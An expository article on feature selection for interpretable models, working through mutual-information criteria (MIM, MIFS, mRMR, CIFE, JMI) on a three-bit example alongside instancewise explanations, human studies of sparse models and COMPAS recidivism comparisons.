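# Feature selection for interpretable models: mutual-information criteria and per-instance feature importance

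## Features, feature selection and the measures of information they rest on

Feature selection is the process by which an analyst or algorithm chooses which input variables a predictive model will use. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives three reasons to do it: better predictions, cheaper predictions and a better understanding of the process behind the data. The third reason makes feature selection a tool for interpretability, the effort to build models whose workings people can follow. More recent methods identify which inputs mattered for a single prediction, such as one about a particular patient or film review. Both kinds of selection use mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

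Feature selection became more necessary as datasets gained variables. Guyon and Elisseeff recall that in 1997 few areas of application used more than 40 features. Six years later they were introducing papers on gene studies with 6,000 to 60,000 variables and usually fewer than 100 patients. With so many variables and so few patients, a flexible model can easily overfit, meaning it finds patterns that don't hold for new patients.

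### Selecting features and constructing them

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as a blood pressure, a word in a document or a pixel. Guyon and Elisseeff reserve the word for variables built from the raw inputs, though they use "feature" and "variable" interchangeably where the distinction doesn't matter. Feature selection leaves the features it keeps unchanged, while feature construction, also called extraction, makes new features from existing ones. Principal component analysis, for instance, replaces the original variables with a smaller number of weighted sums of them.

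This difference matters a lot to anyone who has to interpret the model. A doctor can make more sense of a blood pressure of 160 than of a weighted sum of blood pressure, age and forty other measurements, even if the sum predicts well. *SAND* (2025), which proposes a new selection method, makes this point about medicine and biology, where the aim is often to identify particular genes. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025), a review, also lists as a disadvantage that extracted features are composites.

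Constructing a feature from several variables can separate classes better than selecting one of them. In one of Guyon and Elisseeff's examples, two variables each separate two classes, with independent noise of the same size. Averaging them keeps the classes just as far apart and cuts the noise by a factor of √2, a gain that an analyst loses by keeping only one variable. According to the bioprocessing review, extraction can also lose information, because most extraction methods preserve only certain structures in the data. Whether selection or extraction loses more depends on the case.

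### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

The standard classification of selection methods turns on how they involve the model that will eventually make the predictions.

A filter scores features from the data alone, before anyone trains a model. The score might be each feature's correlation or mutual information with the target. Filters are fast, and the features they pick do not depend on any one type of model.

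A wrapper trains the model on one subset of features after another and keeps the subset that predicts best on held-out data. Since n features have 2ⁿ subsets, trying them all is impractical for large n, so wrappers usually search only some of them. Forward selection starts with no features and adds the most helpful one at each step, while backward elimination starts with all of them and removes the least helpful.

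An embedded method selects features in the course of training a single model. The lasso, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced, is the usual example. It fits a linear model by least squares, but under a budget on the size of the coefficients:

minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − α − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² subject to Σⱼ |βⱼ| ≤ t

Lowering t, the lasso's limit on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, shrinks the coefficients and sets some to exactly 0, which removes those features from the model. With two features, the coefficient pairs within the limit form a square standing on one corner, and the pair with the lowest error lies where the elliptical contours of the error first touch the square. They often touch it at a corner, where one coefficient is 0. Ridge regression, an older method, limits the sum of squared coefficients instead. Its region is a disc, which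 has no corners, so it shrinks coefficients but hardly ever removes one.

Tibshirani used the lasso to predict the level of prostate specific antigen from eight clinical measurements of men awaiting prostate surgery. It kept three: cancer volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. A conventional search for the best subset chose the same three. But when Tibshirani refitted the model to 200 resampled versions of the data, the middle 90% of the coefficients for prostate weight included 0, so the choice of prostate weight was less secure than it appeared from the fitted model.

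Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, rank filters as the fastest of the three families and wrappers as the slowest and most prone to overfitting. They add that a wrapper's subset may suit only the model used to select it. These comparisons have changed little since. *KGroups* (2026), which proposes a filter for biological data, reproduces a table that rates filters low on predictive performance, low on computation and high on how well the chosen features carry over to other models. Wrappers get the opposite ratings, and embedded methods fall in the middle. These ratings are rules of thumb. Brown and colleagues expect embedded methods to overtake filters as the number of data points grows, and Guyon and Elisseeff note that a coarse search can make a wrapper less prone to overfitting.

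### Entropy and mutual information

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, use a data set small enough to work out by hand. It has three features, a, b and c, each an independent fair coin flip (0 or 1), and a binary label y. When c = 1, y equals a with probability 0.9, and when c = 0, y equals b with probability 0.9.

In this three-bit example, c is a control-flow feature because it determines which of the other two features matters but is never itself evidence for either value of y. Puli and colleagues give a medical example with the same structure. In patients with chest pain, if the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, cardiac imaging is the informative test for predicting death. If the level is normal, the pain may be unrelated to the heart, in which case a chest X-ray is more informative.

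The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The label y in the three-bit example is 0 or 1 equally often, so H(y) = 1 bit.

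Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one learns X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X. It is symmetric and never negative, and it equals 0 exactly when the two variables are independent. The second form is an average over all pairs of values. The logarithm for one pair is the pointwise mutual information, which is the starting point for scoring single cases.

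Here is the calculation for a alone. Half the time c = 1 and y matches a with probability 0.9. The other half of the time y follows b, which has nothing to do with a, so y matches a with probability 0.5. Overall the match has probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7, and

H(y|a) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.881
I(a;y) = 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits

By symmetry, b also gets 0.119 bits. The value for c is 0 bits because y's two values remain equally likely whether c is 0 or 1.

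The same formula works for a group of features taken together. Half the time a and b agree. Then it makes no difference which of them y follows, y matches their common value with probability 0.9, and 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain. When they disagree, y is equally likely to match either, and the full bit remains. So

H(y|a,b) = ½ × 0.469 + ½ × 1 = 0.734
I(a,b;y) = 1 − 0.734 = 0.266 bits (0.2655 before rounding)

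Given all three features, one always knows which bit y follows. The remaining uncertainty of 0.469 bits comes from the random one-in-ten flips, so I(a,b,c;y) = 0.531 bits and no model can do better.

Many papers use natural logarithms and so measure information in nats instead of bits. Puli and colleagues do this, so a fair binary label has an entropy of 0.69 in their results. Mutual information also depends on how uncertain the variables were to begin with, so *Estimation of Cell-to-Cell Variation and State of Health for Battery Modules* (2026) divides it by the smaller of the two variables' entropies. In the three-bit example, y has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, so 0.531 bits of mutual information is 53.1% of its uncertainty.

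Mutual information can detect nonlinear relations that correlation misses. If x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x², the correlation between them is 0, though x determines y; their mutual information is 0.918 bits, all of y's entropy. *Using Mutual Information for Selecting Features in Supervised Neural Net Learning* (Battiti, 1994) argues for mutual information with the example of exclusive-or, where the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each input has zero correlation with the output, while the pair of inputs has 1 bit of mutual information with it. This comparison somewhat favors mutual information because it sets single inputs against a pair, and each input's own mutual information with the output is also 0. Battiti's other argument is stronger. Changing a feature's units, or rescaling it by any smooth invertible function, leaves the mutual information unchanged,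 whereas a change of units alone can alter the result of a principal component analysis.

### Conditional mutual information and the chain rule

A feature's value to a model depends on what the model already has. Conditional mutual information captures this:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the information X gives about Y to someone who already knows Z. When a and b agree, c adds nothing, but when they disagree, which happens half the time, learning c reduces the uncertainty about y from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, a gain of 0.531 bits. Averaged over both cases, I(c;y|a,b) = 0.266 bits, even though the mutual information between c and y is 0.

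The chain rule ties these quantities together. The information in a group of features is the information in one part of it plus what the rest adds once one knows that part:

I(X,Z;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z)

In the three-bit example, the information in a and b, plus what c adds to them, is 0.2655 + 0.2655 = 0.531 bits, which matches the direct calculation. Brown and colleagues apply the rule to feature selection by letting Z be the features kept and X the features discarded. The data determine the total on the left, so maximising the information kept is the same as minimising the information discarded.

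Whether c is an important feature therefore depends on the definition of importance. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several notions of an unimportant feature that the literature tends to conflate. A feature can be irrelevant because I(X;Y) = 0, or because its mutual information with Y is 0 given all the other features. c is irrelevant by the first definition, but by the second it accounts for half of everything one can learn about y. With plenty of data, a linear regression of y on the three bits gives a and b coefficients of 0.4 each and c a coefficient of 0, so the lasso drops c whatever the budget. To keep c, the analyst would have to add products such as a × c as features, as Guyon and Elisseeff advise when one suspects that features depend on each other.

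Researchers began to build filters on these quantities in the early 1990s. Brown and colleagues list seventeen such criteria published up to 2011, starting with Lewis, who in 1992 ranked features by their individual mutual information with the label. In 1994, Battiti defined the full task as finding, out of n features, the k that together have the largest mutual information with the label, and explained why nobody could do this exactly. Choosing 10 features out of 100 would mean comparing about 17 trillion subsets, and one of the better estimation methods of the time needed millions of samples once a subset had more than three or four features. The criteria that followed approximate the answer in different ways.

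### One subset for all cases, or one for each

All the methods so far choose a single subset of features and apply it to every case. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced instancewise feature selection, which can choose a different subset for each case. Their explainer is a function that takes a case and returns k features, where the user sets k. They train it to maximise the mutual information between the selected features and the response.

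The three-bit example shows how much can be gained by choosing features separately for each case. Suppose a reader will look at only two features. Any fixed pair (a and b, a and c, or b and c) wastes one of its two places in many cases and gives 0.266 bits about y. A rule that shows c with a when c = 1, and c with b when c = 0, gives the full 0.531 bits.

If the reader will look at only one feature, the natural rule is to show a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. The choice between a and b then reveals the value of c, which the reader never sees. Puli and colleagues call this problem encoding. A fixed subset avoids it because a choice that never varies carries no information.

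### Explaining the data or explaining a model

The meaning of every formula above depends on where y comes from. If y is the real label, such as whether the patient died, then I(X;y) describes the world, and the result is a data explanation. If y is the output of a trained model, the same formula describes the model. Puli and colleagues complain that the literature often blends the two, and they distinguish them by the distribution of the label. The inputs come from the same population in both cases, but the label comes either from nature or from the model's conditional probabilities. Battiti's filter takes y from labelled data, while *Learning to Explain* takes it from the model under study.

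A feature's importance in the data can be very different from its importance to a model. In the three-bit example, a and b deserve equal credit for explaining the data, since each has 0.119 bits of information about y. A crude model that ignores b and c and always predicts that y equals a is right 70% of the time. For this model, a has 1 bit of information about the output and b has none.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines the same choice for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging what each feature adds over every order in which they could be introduced. One version of the calculation breaks the correlations between features and credits only those the model uses. The other preserves the correlations, so it also credits features that are merely correlated with the ones the model uses. In a linear model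 of five-year mortality that did not include body mass index as an input, the first version gave body mass index zero importance. The second gave it some importance because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs the model did have.

They argue that each version has its use. An explanation for a rejected loan applicant should explain the bank's model. The team trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features both ways, and replaced up to ten of the top features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the ranking that is faithful to the model. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model that ranking orders features by exactly how much setting each one to its average changes the prediction.

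The second case is more informative. The team took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso. The ranking that respects correlations recovered more of the 40 genes. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, but a biologist looking for candidates to test does not want those genes to score zero just because one fitted model left them out.

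*xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for measuring feature importance, also distinguishes a feature's importance to the learning procedure from its importance to one fitted model and its importance in the population. In the three-bit data, a procedure that keeps only the single best feature would select a in some samples and b in others. Each model would rely entirely on one of them, although the procedure is no more likely to select one than the other.

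## Does using fewer features make a model easier to understand?

The usual argument for small subsets starts from the fact that a person can work out a two-feature model's prediction by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls this property simulatability, meaning that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and do every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. A sparse linear model fitted with the lasso is easier to simulate than a dense one with the same inputs. By this definition, a model's size matters more than its type, so a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

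Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models they can understand from the start when the stakes are high, instead of fitting a second model to explain an opaque one. The second model doesn't match the first everywhere, or it would make the first unnecessary, so some of its explanations are wrong. For tabular data, Rudin often favours sparse models, because people can handle only about seven things at once (7 ± 2), and with so few features they can see how all of them work together.

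Using fewer inputs also leaves fewer chances for data errors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, which requires more than 130 inputs. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each entry, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file, compared with 2% for a model with two inputs. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, because a wrong age affects the prediction more when age is one of only two inputs. A short formula also makes omissions visible. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many of them don't know this.

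### Two features against eight

All of this is about what a person could do with a small model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested what people actually do, in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Most used a linear regression model with either two features, the number of bathrooms and the square footage, or eight. Half of the people with each model saw its coefficients and half saw only its predictions, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose ordinary apartments on which the two models agreed to the nearest $100,000, so that only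 the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its output (p < 0.001). They seem to have learned the formula. In a pilot for a later experiment, the estimates of people in this condition were already closer to the model's before they saw its prediction for the apartment, probably because they remembered that it added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

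But they didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely than people given an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people adjusting its predictions. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference nearly disappeared when the team repeated the experiment.

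The twelfth apartment was invented to test whether people would catch a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it gave bathrooms such a large weight. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups' estimates differed from the model's prediction by similar amounts.

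The number of features had no strong effect on whether people corrected the mistake, so this result is not evidence against small models. The harm came from showing the coefficients. When the team repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, the main results held. In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's output, strayed furthest from its predictions and made the largest errors on price. So if people will see a model's workings, two features seem better than eight, although the team had not planned that comparison in advance.

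The remaining experiments point to information overload. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw any model, and those who then saw coefficients corrected the mistakes as well as everyone else. In the fourth, 800 people saw the two-feature model, with or without its coefficients. Again, seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the price of the odd apartments, but the researchers found no significant difference when a message told people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

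All four experiments used laypeople and essentially one linear model of one neighbourhood. People with the two-feature model could also see six facts that it did not use, and may have thought it crude. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also point out that they read the model's coefficients to design apartments it would get wrong, which is the kind of checking Rudin has in mind. A small visible model may well help someone who has time to audit it but do little for someone who has to make twelve estimates in a row.

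Newer evidence is more limited. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people answered questions about a model that adds up one contribution per feature, where a contribution can depend on the values of other features. Across five warm-up questions, 83.2% of their answers were correct. People can evidently learn to read such a model, but the study did not vary the number of features. Feature selections that change from case to case also need separate tests with people.

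### What a small subset costs in accuracy

Dropping a feature can improve predictions by reducing overfitting, even though it never adds information about the target. *Beyond Literacy* (2026), which tries to predict whether people will interpret a chart correctly, compares three types of model with and without feature selection on 32 datasets. Its main measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Selection raised the median AUC from 0.686 to 0.724 for logistic regression and from 0.660 to 0.718 for a neural network. The median for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, went from 0.684 to 0.681, perhaps because its trees already make little use of most useless features.

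Models with far fewer features than COMPAS have predicted recidivism about as accurately. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, used the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, including any arrest in the two years after each person's COMPAS assessment. COMPAS, which they describe as using 137 features, predicted correctly for 65.4% of them. A logistic regression with seven features, covering sex, age, the current charge and criminal record, predicted correctly for 66.6%. A version with only age and the number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS in both accuracy and bias, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. Rudin reports the same accuracy for three if-then rules that use only age and past crimes.

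The "2 against 137" version of this result needs some correction. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, object that COMPAS collects many items but uses relatively few of them in its overall risk score. They also argue that prediction isn't the only purpose of an assessment. A probation officer can do something about a defendant's unemployment or drug use, but not about age or past convictions. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, said in a reply that appears in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that the result further confirmed that COMPAS reaches the accepted standard for such tools, an AUC of 0.70. COMPAS may reach that standard, but a two-feature model that performs equally well would too.

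A more serious problem is that accuracy can be too coarse to show what extra features add. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, first repeated the original comparison and found similar accuracy, with 64% for laypeople, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. They then used two datasets from another risk tool to compare models with five risk factors against models with fifteen. The ten extra factors barely changed the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, but they improved the models' ranking of people by risk. Only 29% of people in one dataset and 9% in the other reoffended. Hardly anyone's estimated risk exceeded 50%, so the best yes-or-no prediction was "no" for almost everyone with either set of factors.

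The three-bit example behaves in much the same way:

| Features the model uses | Information about y | Best possible accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| a alone, or b alone | 0.119 bits | 70% | 0.70 |
| any two | 0.266 bits | 70% | 0.80 |
| all three | 0.531 bits | 90% | 0.90 |

Adding feature b to feature a leaves the accuracy at 70%. When the two agree, the best guess is the one a alone would have given, and it is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, any guess has a 50% chance of being right. Adding b therefore lets the model distinguish the 90% cases from the 50% cases. Someone who only has to say yes or no can drop b without losing accuracy, but someone who has to decide which cases deserve a second look needs it.

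Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments gained little or nothing from the additional factors. When they had all fifteen and received no feedback on their answers, the half of defendants they rated riskiest in the 9% dataset contained 58% of those who went on to reoffend, compared with 80% for the statistical model's riskiest half. Extra features can therefore carry information that a person can't use, so choosing the subset size involves a trade-off in cases like this.

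Rudin denies that such a trade-off is inevitable. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again improved performance more, and the most accurate models this produced were sparse. Her claim covers structured data with meaningful features. It is mainly about simple versus complicated models, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular feature can be dropped.

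Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, limits the number of components (features, patterns and pairs of features) in a classifier. Across 40 datasets, the classifier's mean AUC was within 1.4 points, on a 100-point scale, of that of gradient-boosted ensembles, which add up large numbers of decision trees. It used roughly 14 to 28 times fewer components than the ensembles. An Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a curve for each feature and terms for some pairs, had a slightly but significantly higher AUC, but its tables were much larger for a reader to inspect.

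Sparse methods often begin by discarding every feature that looks uninformative on its own, which in the three-bit example would eliminate c. Krishnamoorthy's method also scores pairs of features, by taking the information the two give together and subtracting what each gives alone. For a and c the score is 0.266 − 0.119 − 0 = 0.147 bits, so c can still be selected. The method outperformed every other method tested on datasets where features were weak alone but strong in pairs, and did worse where three or more had to act together. Sixteen of the 40 datasets were synthetic tests of interactions, so the average gap of 1.4 points may not hold on an ordinary dataset.

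### Opaque features, stand-ins and complicated formulas

Using fewer features doesn't make a model easier to understand if nobody knows what those features mean. Lipton treats having understandable parts as a separate requirement, called decomposability, under which each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation. A model with three anonymous or heavily engineered features is easy to simulate but fails this requirement. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some evidence from people. It tested features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes another model's internal activity using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 277 responses from 32 paid volunteers, most of these features helped people distinguish early from late stages of training. But several were so subtle that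 people had trouble recognising them in short pieces of text, and features that seemed interesting turned out to be much harder to use on a task.

Correlation causes a different problem, because a removed feature can still influence predictions through a correlated feature that remains. Suppose the three-bit example had a fourth feature, d, a copy of a with random errors one time in ten, and a rule forbade using a. Then y would match d with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and d would provide 0.075 bits of information about y, or 63% of what a provided.

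Most models of reoffending leave out race but use age and criminal history, and Rudin found that both correlate with race in every dataset her group had examined. A reader who sees that race isn't among the inputs may wrongly conclude that the scores don't differ by race. Neighbourhood can also stand in for race. Using data from Broward County, Jabri (2019) found in *Predictive Power at What Cost?* that information about defendants' neighbourhoods hardly improved the predictions but substantially widened the gaps in risk scores and false positives between racial and economic groups. A smaller set of features would have been fairer and almost as accurate, but an analyst would have to measure the gaps to find that out.

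Dropping a feature can also change the meaning of those that remain. In Lipton's example, the coefficient for flu vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Without those features, vaccination partly acts as a proxy for vulnerability, so the vaccine can appear to cause flu. The smaller model is easier to read but more likely to mislead. Since several small subsets of features often predict about equally well, a reader's conclusions may depend on which one the algorithm happened to keep.

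A model that uses only a few features can still be hard to follow if it combines them in complicated ways. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, and a model can treat each one differently. Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the computation needed for one prediction. A balanced decision tree with 4,096 leaves needs only 12 yes-or-no tests per case, so a person could trace any single prediction but still have little idea of what the tree does overall.

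For this reason, some researchers limit or test the formula as well as the number of inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, caps the depth of its decision trees and includes methods that search for the smallest tree or the shortest formula. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested people with multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output and how it would behave as one variable varied over a range.

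In the three-bit example, the best linear formula on two features gives the probability that y is 1 as 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b, and it is right 70% of the time. The rule "if c = 1, answer a; otherwise answer b" uses a third feature, but it is right 90% of the time and most people would find it easier to remember.

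## Choosing a subset by mutual information

That rule is easy to write for someone who already knows that c matters, but a selection method has to discover this from the data, and c looks uninformative on its own. Designers built most of the mutual-information filters that appeared between 1992 and 2011 by intuition, adding one term to reward useful features and another to penalise duplicates. Brown and colleagues instead started from a standard statistical goal, making the observed labels as probable as possible, and derived a score from it. Many of the older scores are simplified versions of this one, each with its own assumptions about the data.

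### Splitting the loss into three parts

Suppose an analyst keeps a set S of features, discards the rest, U, and fits a model that gives each label a probability q(y|s). A common measure of fit is the conditional log-likelihood, the average log probability that the model gives to the correct label. With a minus sign it becomes a loss to minimise. For one case, let p(y|s) be the true probability of the label given the kept features, and p(y|x) its true probability given all the features. Then

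−log q(y|s) = log [p(y|s) / q(y|s)] + log [p(y|x) / p(y|s)] − log p(y|x)

because the extra terms cancel. Averaging over unlimited data gives

loss = model misfit + I(U;Y|S) + H(Y|X)

The misfit depends on how closely the model's probabilities match the true ones for the features it received. The middle term is the information lost by discarding features, and it depends only on which features are chosen. The last term is the uncertainty that remains even with every feature, so no choice of model or features can reduce it.

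In the three-bit example, the formula 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b gives the exact probabilities given only a and b, so its misfit is 0 and its loss is 0.2655 + 0.4690 = 0.7345 bits. A model that received a and b but ignored b would have at least 0.147 bits more loss, all of it misfit.

A filter minimises the middle term first and leaves the misfit to whoever builds the model. Brown and colleagues call this the filter assumption and point out that all filters make it implicitly. It can fail when the model is too simple. *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (Beraha, Metelli and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two features, Z and e^Z, and a target that is a weighted sum of both. Either feature determines the other, so a filter can discard one without losing any information. But a linear model needs both, because it can't compute e^Z from Z. The opposite problem occurs in the three-bit example,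 where a good filter keeps c but a linear model doesn't use it.

### Adding and removing one feature at a time

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2016) note in *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* that finding the feature set of a given size with the most information is NP-hard in general. No known method for finding it stays fast as the number of features grows. The usual substitute is a greedy search, which makes the best single change at each step.

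By the chain rule, moving a feature Xₖ from U to S reduces the discarded information by exactly I(Xₖ;Y|S). For the greatest reduction at each step, forward selection adds the feature with the largest I(Xₖ;Y|S), and it should stop when every remaining feature scores 0. Backward elimination removes the feature that adds least to the others. Strictly, it should do so only if that contribution is 0, although estimates from real data are rarely exactly 0.

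On the three-bit example, forward selection begins with a or b, which score 0.119 bits each. If it takes a, then b and c tie at 0.147 bits, and whichever comes last adds 0.266. Because the gains grow at each step, an analyst who expected diminishing returns might well stop too early. Backward elimination avoids this problem. It starts with all three features, and removing any one of them loses 0.266 bits, so c looks as valuable as a or b from the start.

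Forward selection can also fail at the first step. *Theoretical Foundations of Forward Feature Selection Methods based on Mutual Information* (Macedo, Oliveira and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which X and Y are each −1 or 1 with equal probability and the class is (X + Y)², which is exclusive-or in another form. Neither feature alone gives any information about the class, so a forward search that stops when all scores are 0 selects nothing, while a backward search keeps both features.

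For this reason, Macedo and colleagues separate two kinds of useless feature that earlier work often treated as one. If the selected features completely determine a candidate, it will stay redundant whatever the search adds later, so the analyst can delete it. A candidate that adds nothing yet but is not fully determined by the selected features, such as c at the first step, may become useful later.

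### Relevance, redundancy and the missing term

The exact score I(Xₖ;Y|S) is hard to use in practice because it requires the joint distribution of all the selected features. The review *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection* gives the example of ten binary features, which have 1,024 possible combinations, so 1,000 cases leave about one for each. A single binary feature would have about 500 cases per value. Researchers therefore replace the exact score with one they can compute from a few features at a time.

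To see what they leave out, it helps to rewrite the score:

I(Xₖ;Y|S) = I(Xₖ;Y) − I(Xₖ;S) + I(Xₖ;S|Y)

The first term is the candidate's relevance, and the second is its redundancy with the features already selected. Both match the common advice to choose features that predict the target and don't repeat each other. The third term, which Brown and colleagues call conditional redundancy, measures how strongly the candidate depends on the selected features among cases with the same label, and it raises the candidate's score. Two correlated features can therefore be worth selecting together if they depend on each other more strongly within classes than overall.

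With a and b selected, all of c's value comes from this third term. The relevance of c is 0, and so is its redundancy, because the three bits are independent coin flips. But c is 1 in nine out of ten cases where y = 1, a = 1 and b = 0, because y probably followed a. Averaged over all cases, this conditional dependence is 0.266 bits.

The last two terms still involve the whole of S. Brown and colleagues reduce them to pairs with one assumption: the selected features are independent of each other given the candidate, and also independent given the candidate and the label. The entropy of the whole set then splits into a sum over its members. After dropping constants that are the same for every candidate, the score becomes

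I(Xₖ;Y) − β Σⱼ I(Xₖ;Xⱼ) + γ Σⱼ I(Xₖ;Xⱼ|Y)

where the sums run over the selected features Xⱼ, and β and γ are both 1. Several well-known criteria use the same formula with other weights. Setting γ to 0 amounts to assuming that features are pairwise independent within each class. Setting β to 0 amounts to assuming that they are pairwise independent overall, so that any dependence in the data must be noise. Intermediate weights express partial belief in these assumptions.

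### Five settings of two weights, and a minimum

In the table, m is the number of features already selected, and the last column gives the score of c once a and b are in the set.

| Criterion | β | γ | Pairwise independence assumed | Score of c (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 0 | 0 | overall and within classes | 0 |
| MIFS | chosen by the user, often 1 | 0 | within classes | 0 |
| mRMR | 1/m | 0 | within classes, and increasingly overall as m grows | 0 |
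| JMI | 1/m | 1/m | both, increasingly as m grows | 0.147 |
| CIFE | 1 | 1 | neither | 0.294 |
| CMIM | none (uses a minimum) | none | no clear interpretation | 0.147 |
| Exact score | – | – | none | 0.266 |

Mutual information maximisation (MIM), Lewis's original method, ranks features by individual relevance, so it can select features that duplicate each other. Suppose the data include d, the copy of a with random errors one time in ten. If three of the four features are to be selected, MIM returns a, b and d, because d has 0.075 bits of information about y and c has none. Yet d adds no information about y beyond that in a and b.

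Battiti's criterion, mutual information feature selection (MIFS), takes a candidate's relevance and subtracts β times the sum of the information it shares with each selected feature. Battiti found that β = 1 often worked best, though without much theory to explain why. Because the penalty is a sum, it grows as more features are selected, while the relevance stays the same size. With β = 1, a candidate that shares 0.05 bits with each of ten selected features loses 0.5 bits, even if it shares much the same information with all of them.

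Minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2005, replaces the sum with an average. In the case just described, the penalty would be 0.05 bits. *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark of selection methods, still includes mRMR in this form, with the first feature chosen by relevance alone.

Peng and colleagues claimed that mRMR was equivalent to the full criterion when features are added one at a time. Brown and colleagues show that this is wrong, because mRMR omits conditional redundancy. In the three-bit example, mRMR gives c a score of 0, the same score it would give a coin flip unrelated to y. Dropping c because of that score would cut the available information from 0.531 bits to 0.266. If the data also include d, mRMR prefers c to d, but only because d's overlap with a pushes d's score below 0.

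Conditional infomax feature extraction (CIFE), which researchers have rediscovered several times, keeps both weights at 1. Its score for c, 0.294 bits, is higher than the true gain because it omits the constants dropped earlier. Here they equal I(a;b) − I(a;b|y) = −0.028 bits, and adding them back gives the correct 0.266. The constants don't affect which candidate is chosen at a given step, but they matter to anyone who reads the score as the number of bits gained.

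The correction works exactly here because the assumption about the selected features holds when c is the candidate. For either value of c, y depends on only one of a and b, so a and b stay independent given c and y. This is unusual. Gao and colleagues argue that the two halves of the assumption generally contradict each other. If the candidate alone explains why the selected features are related, those features should not also depend on the label, unless the label affects them only through the candidate. In that case, the candidate would have been the most informative feature, and the search should have picked it first. Their argument does not apply to the three-bit example because c determines whether y depends on a or b. If a and c are selected and b is the candidate, the assumption fails in this example too.

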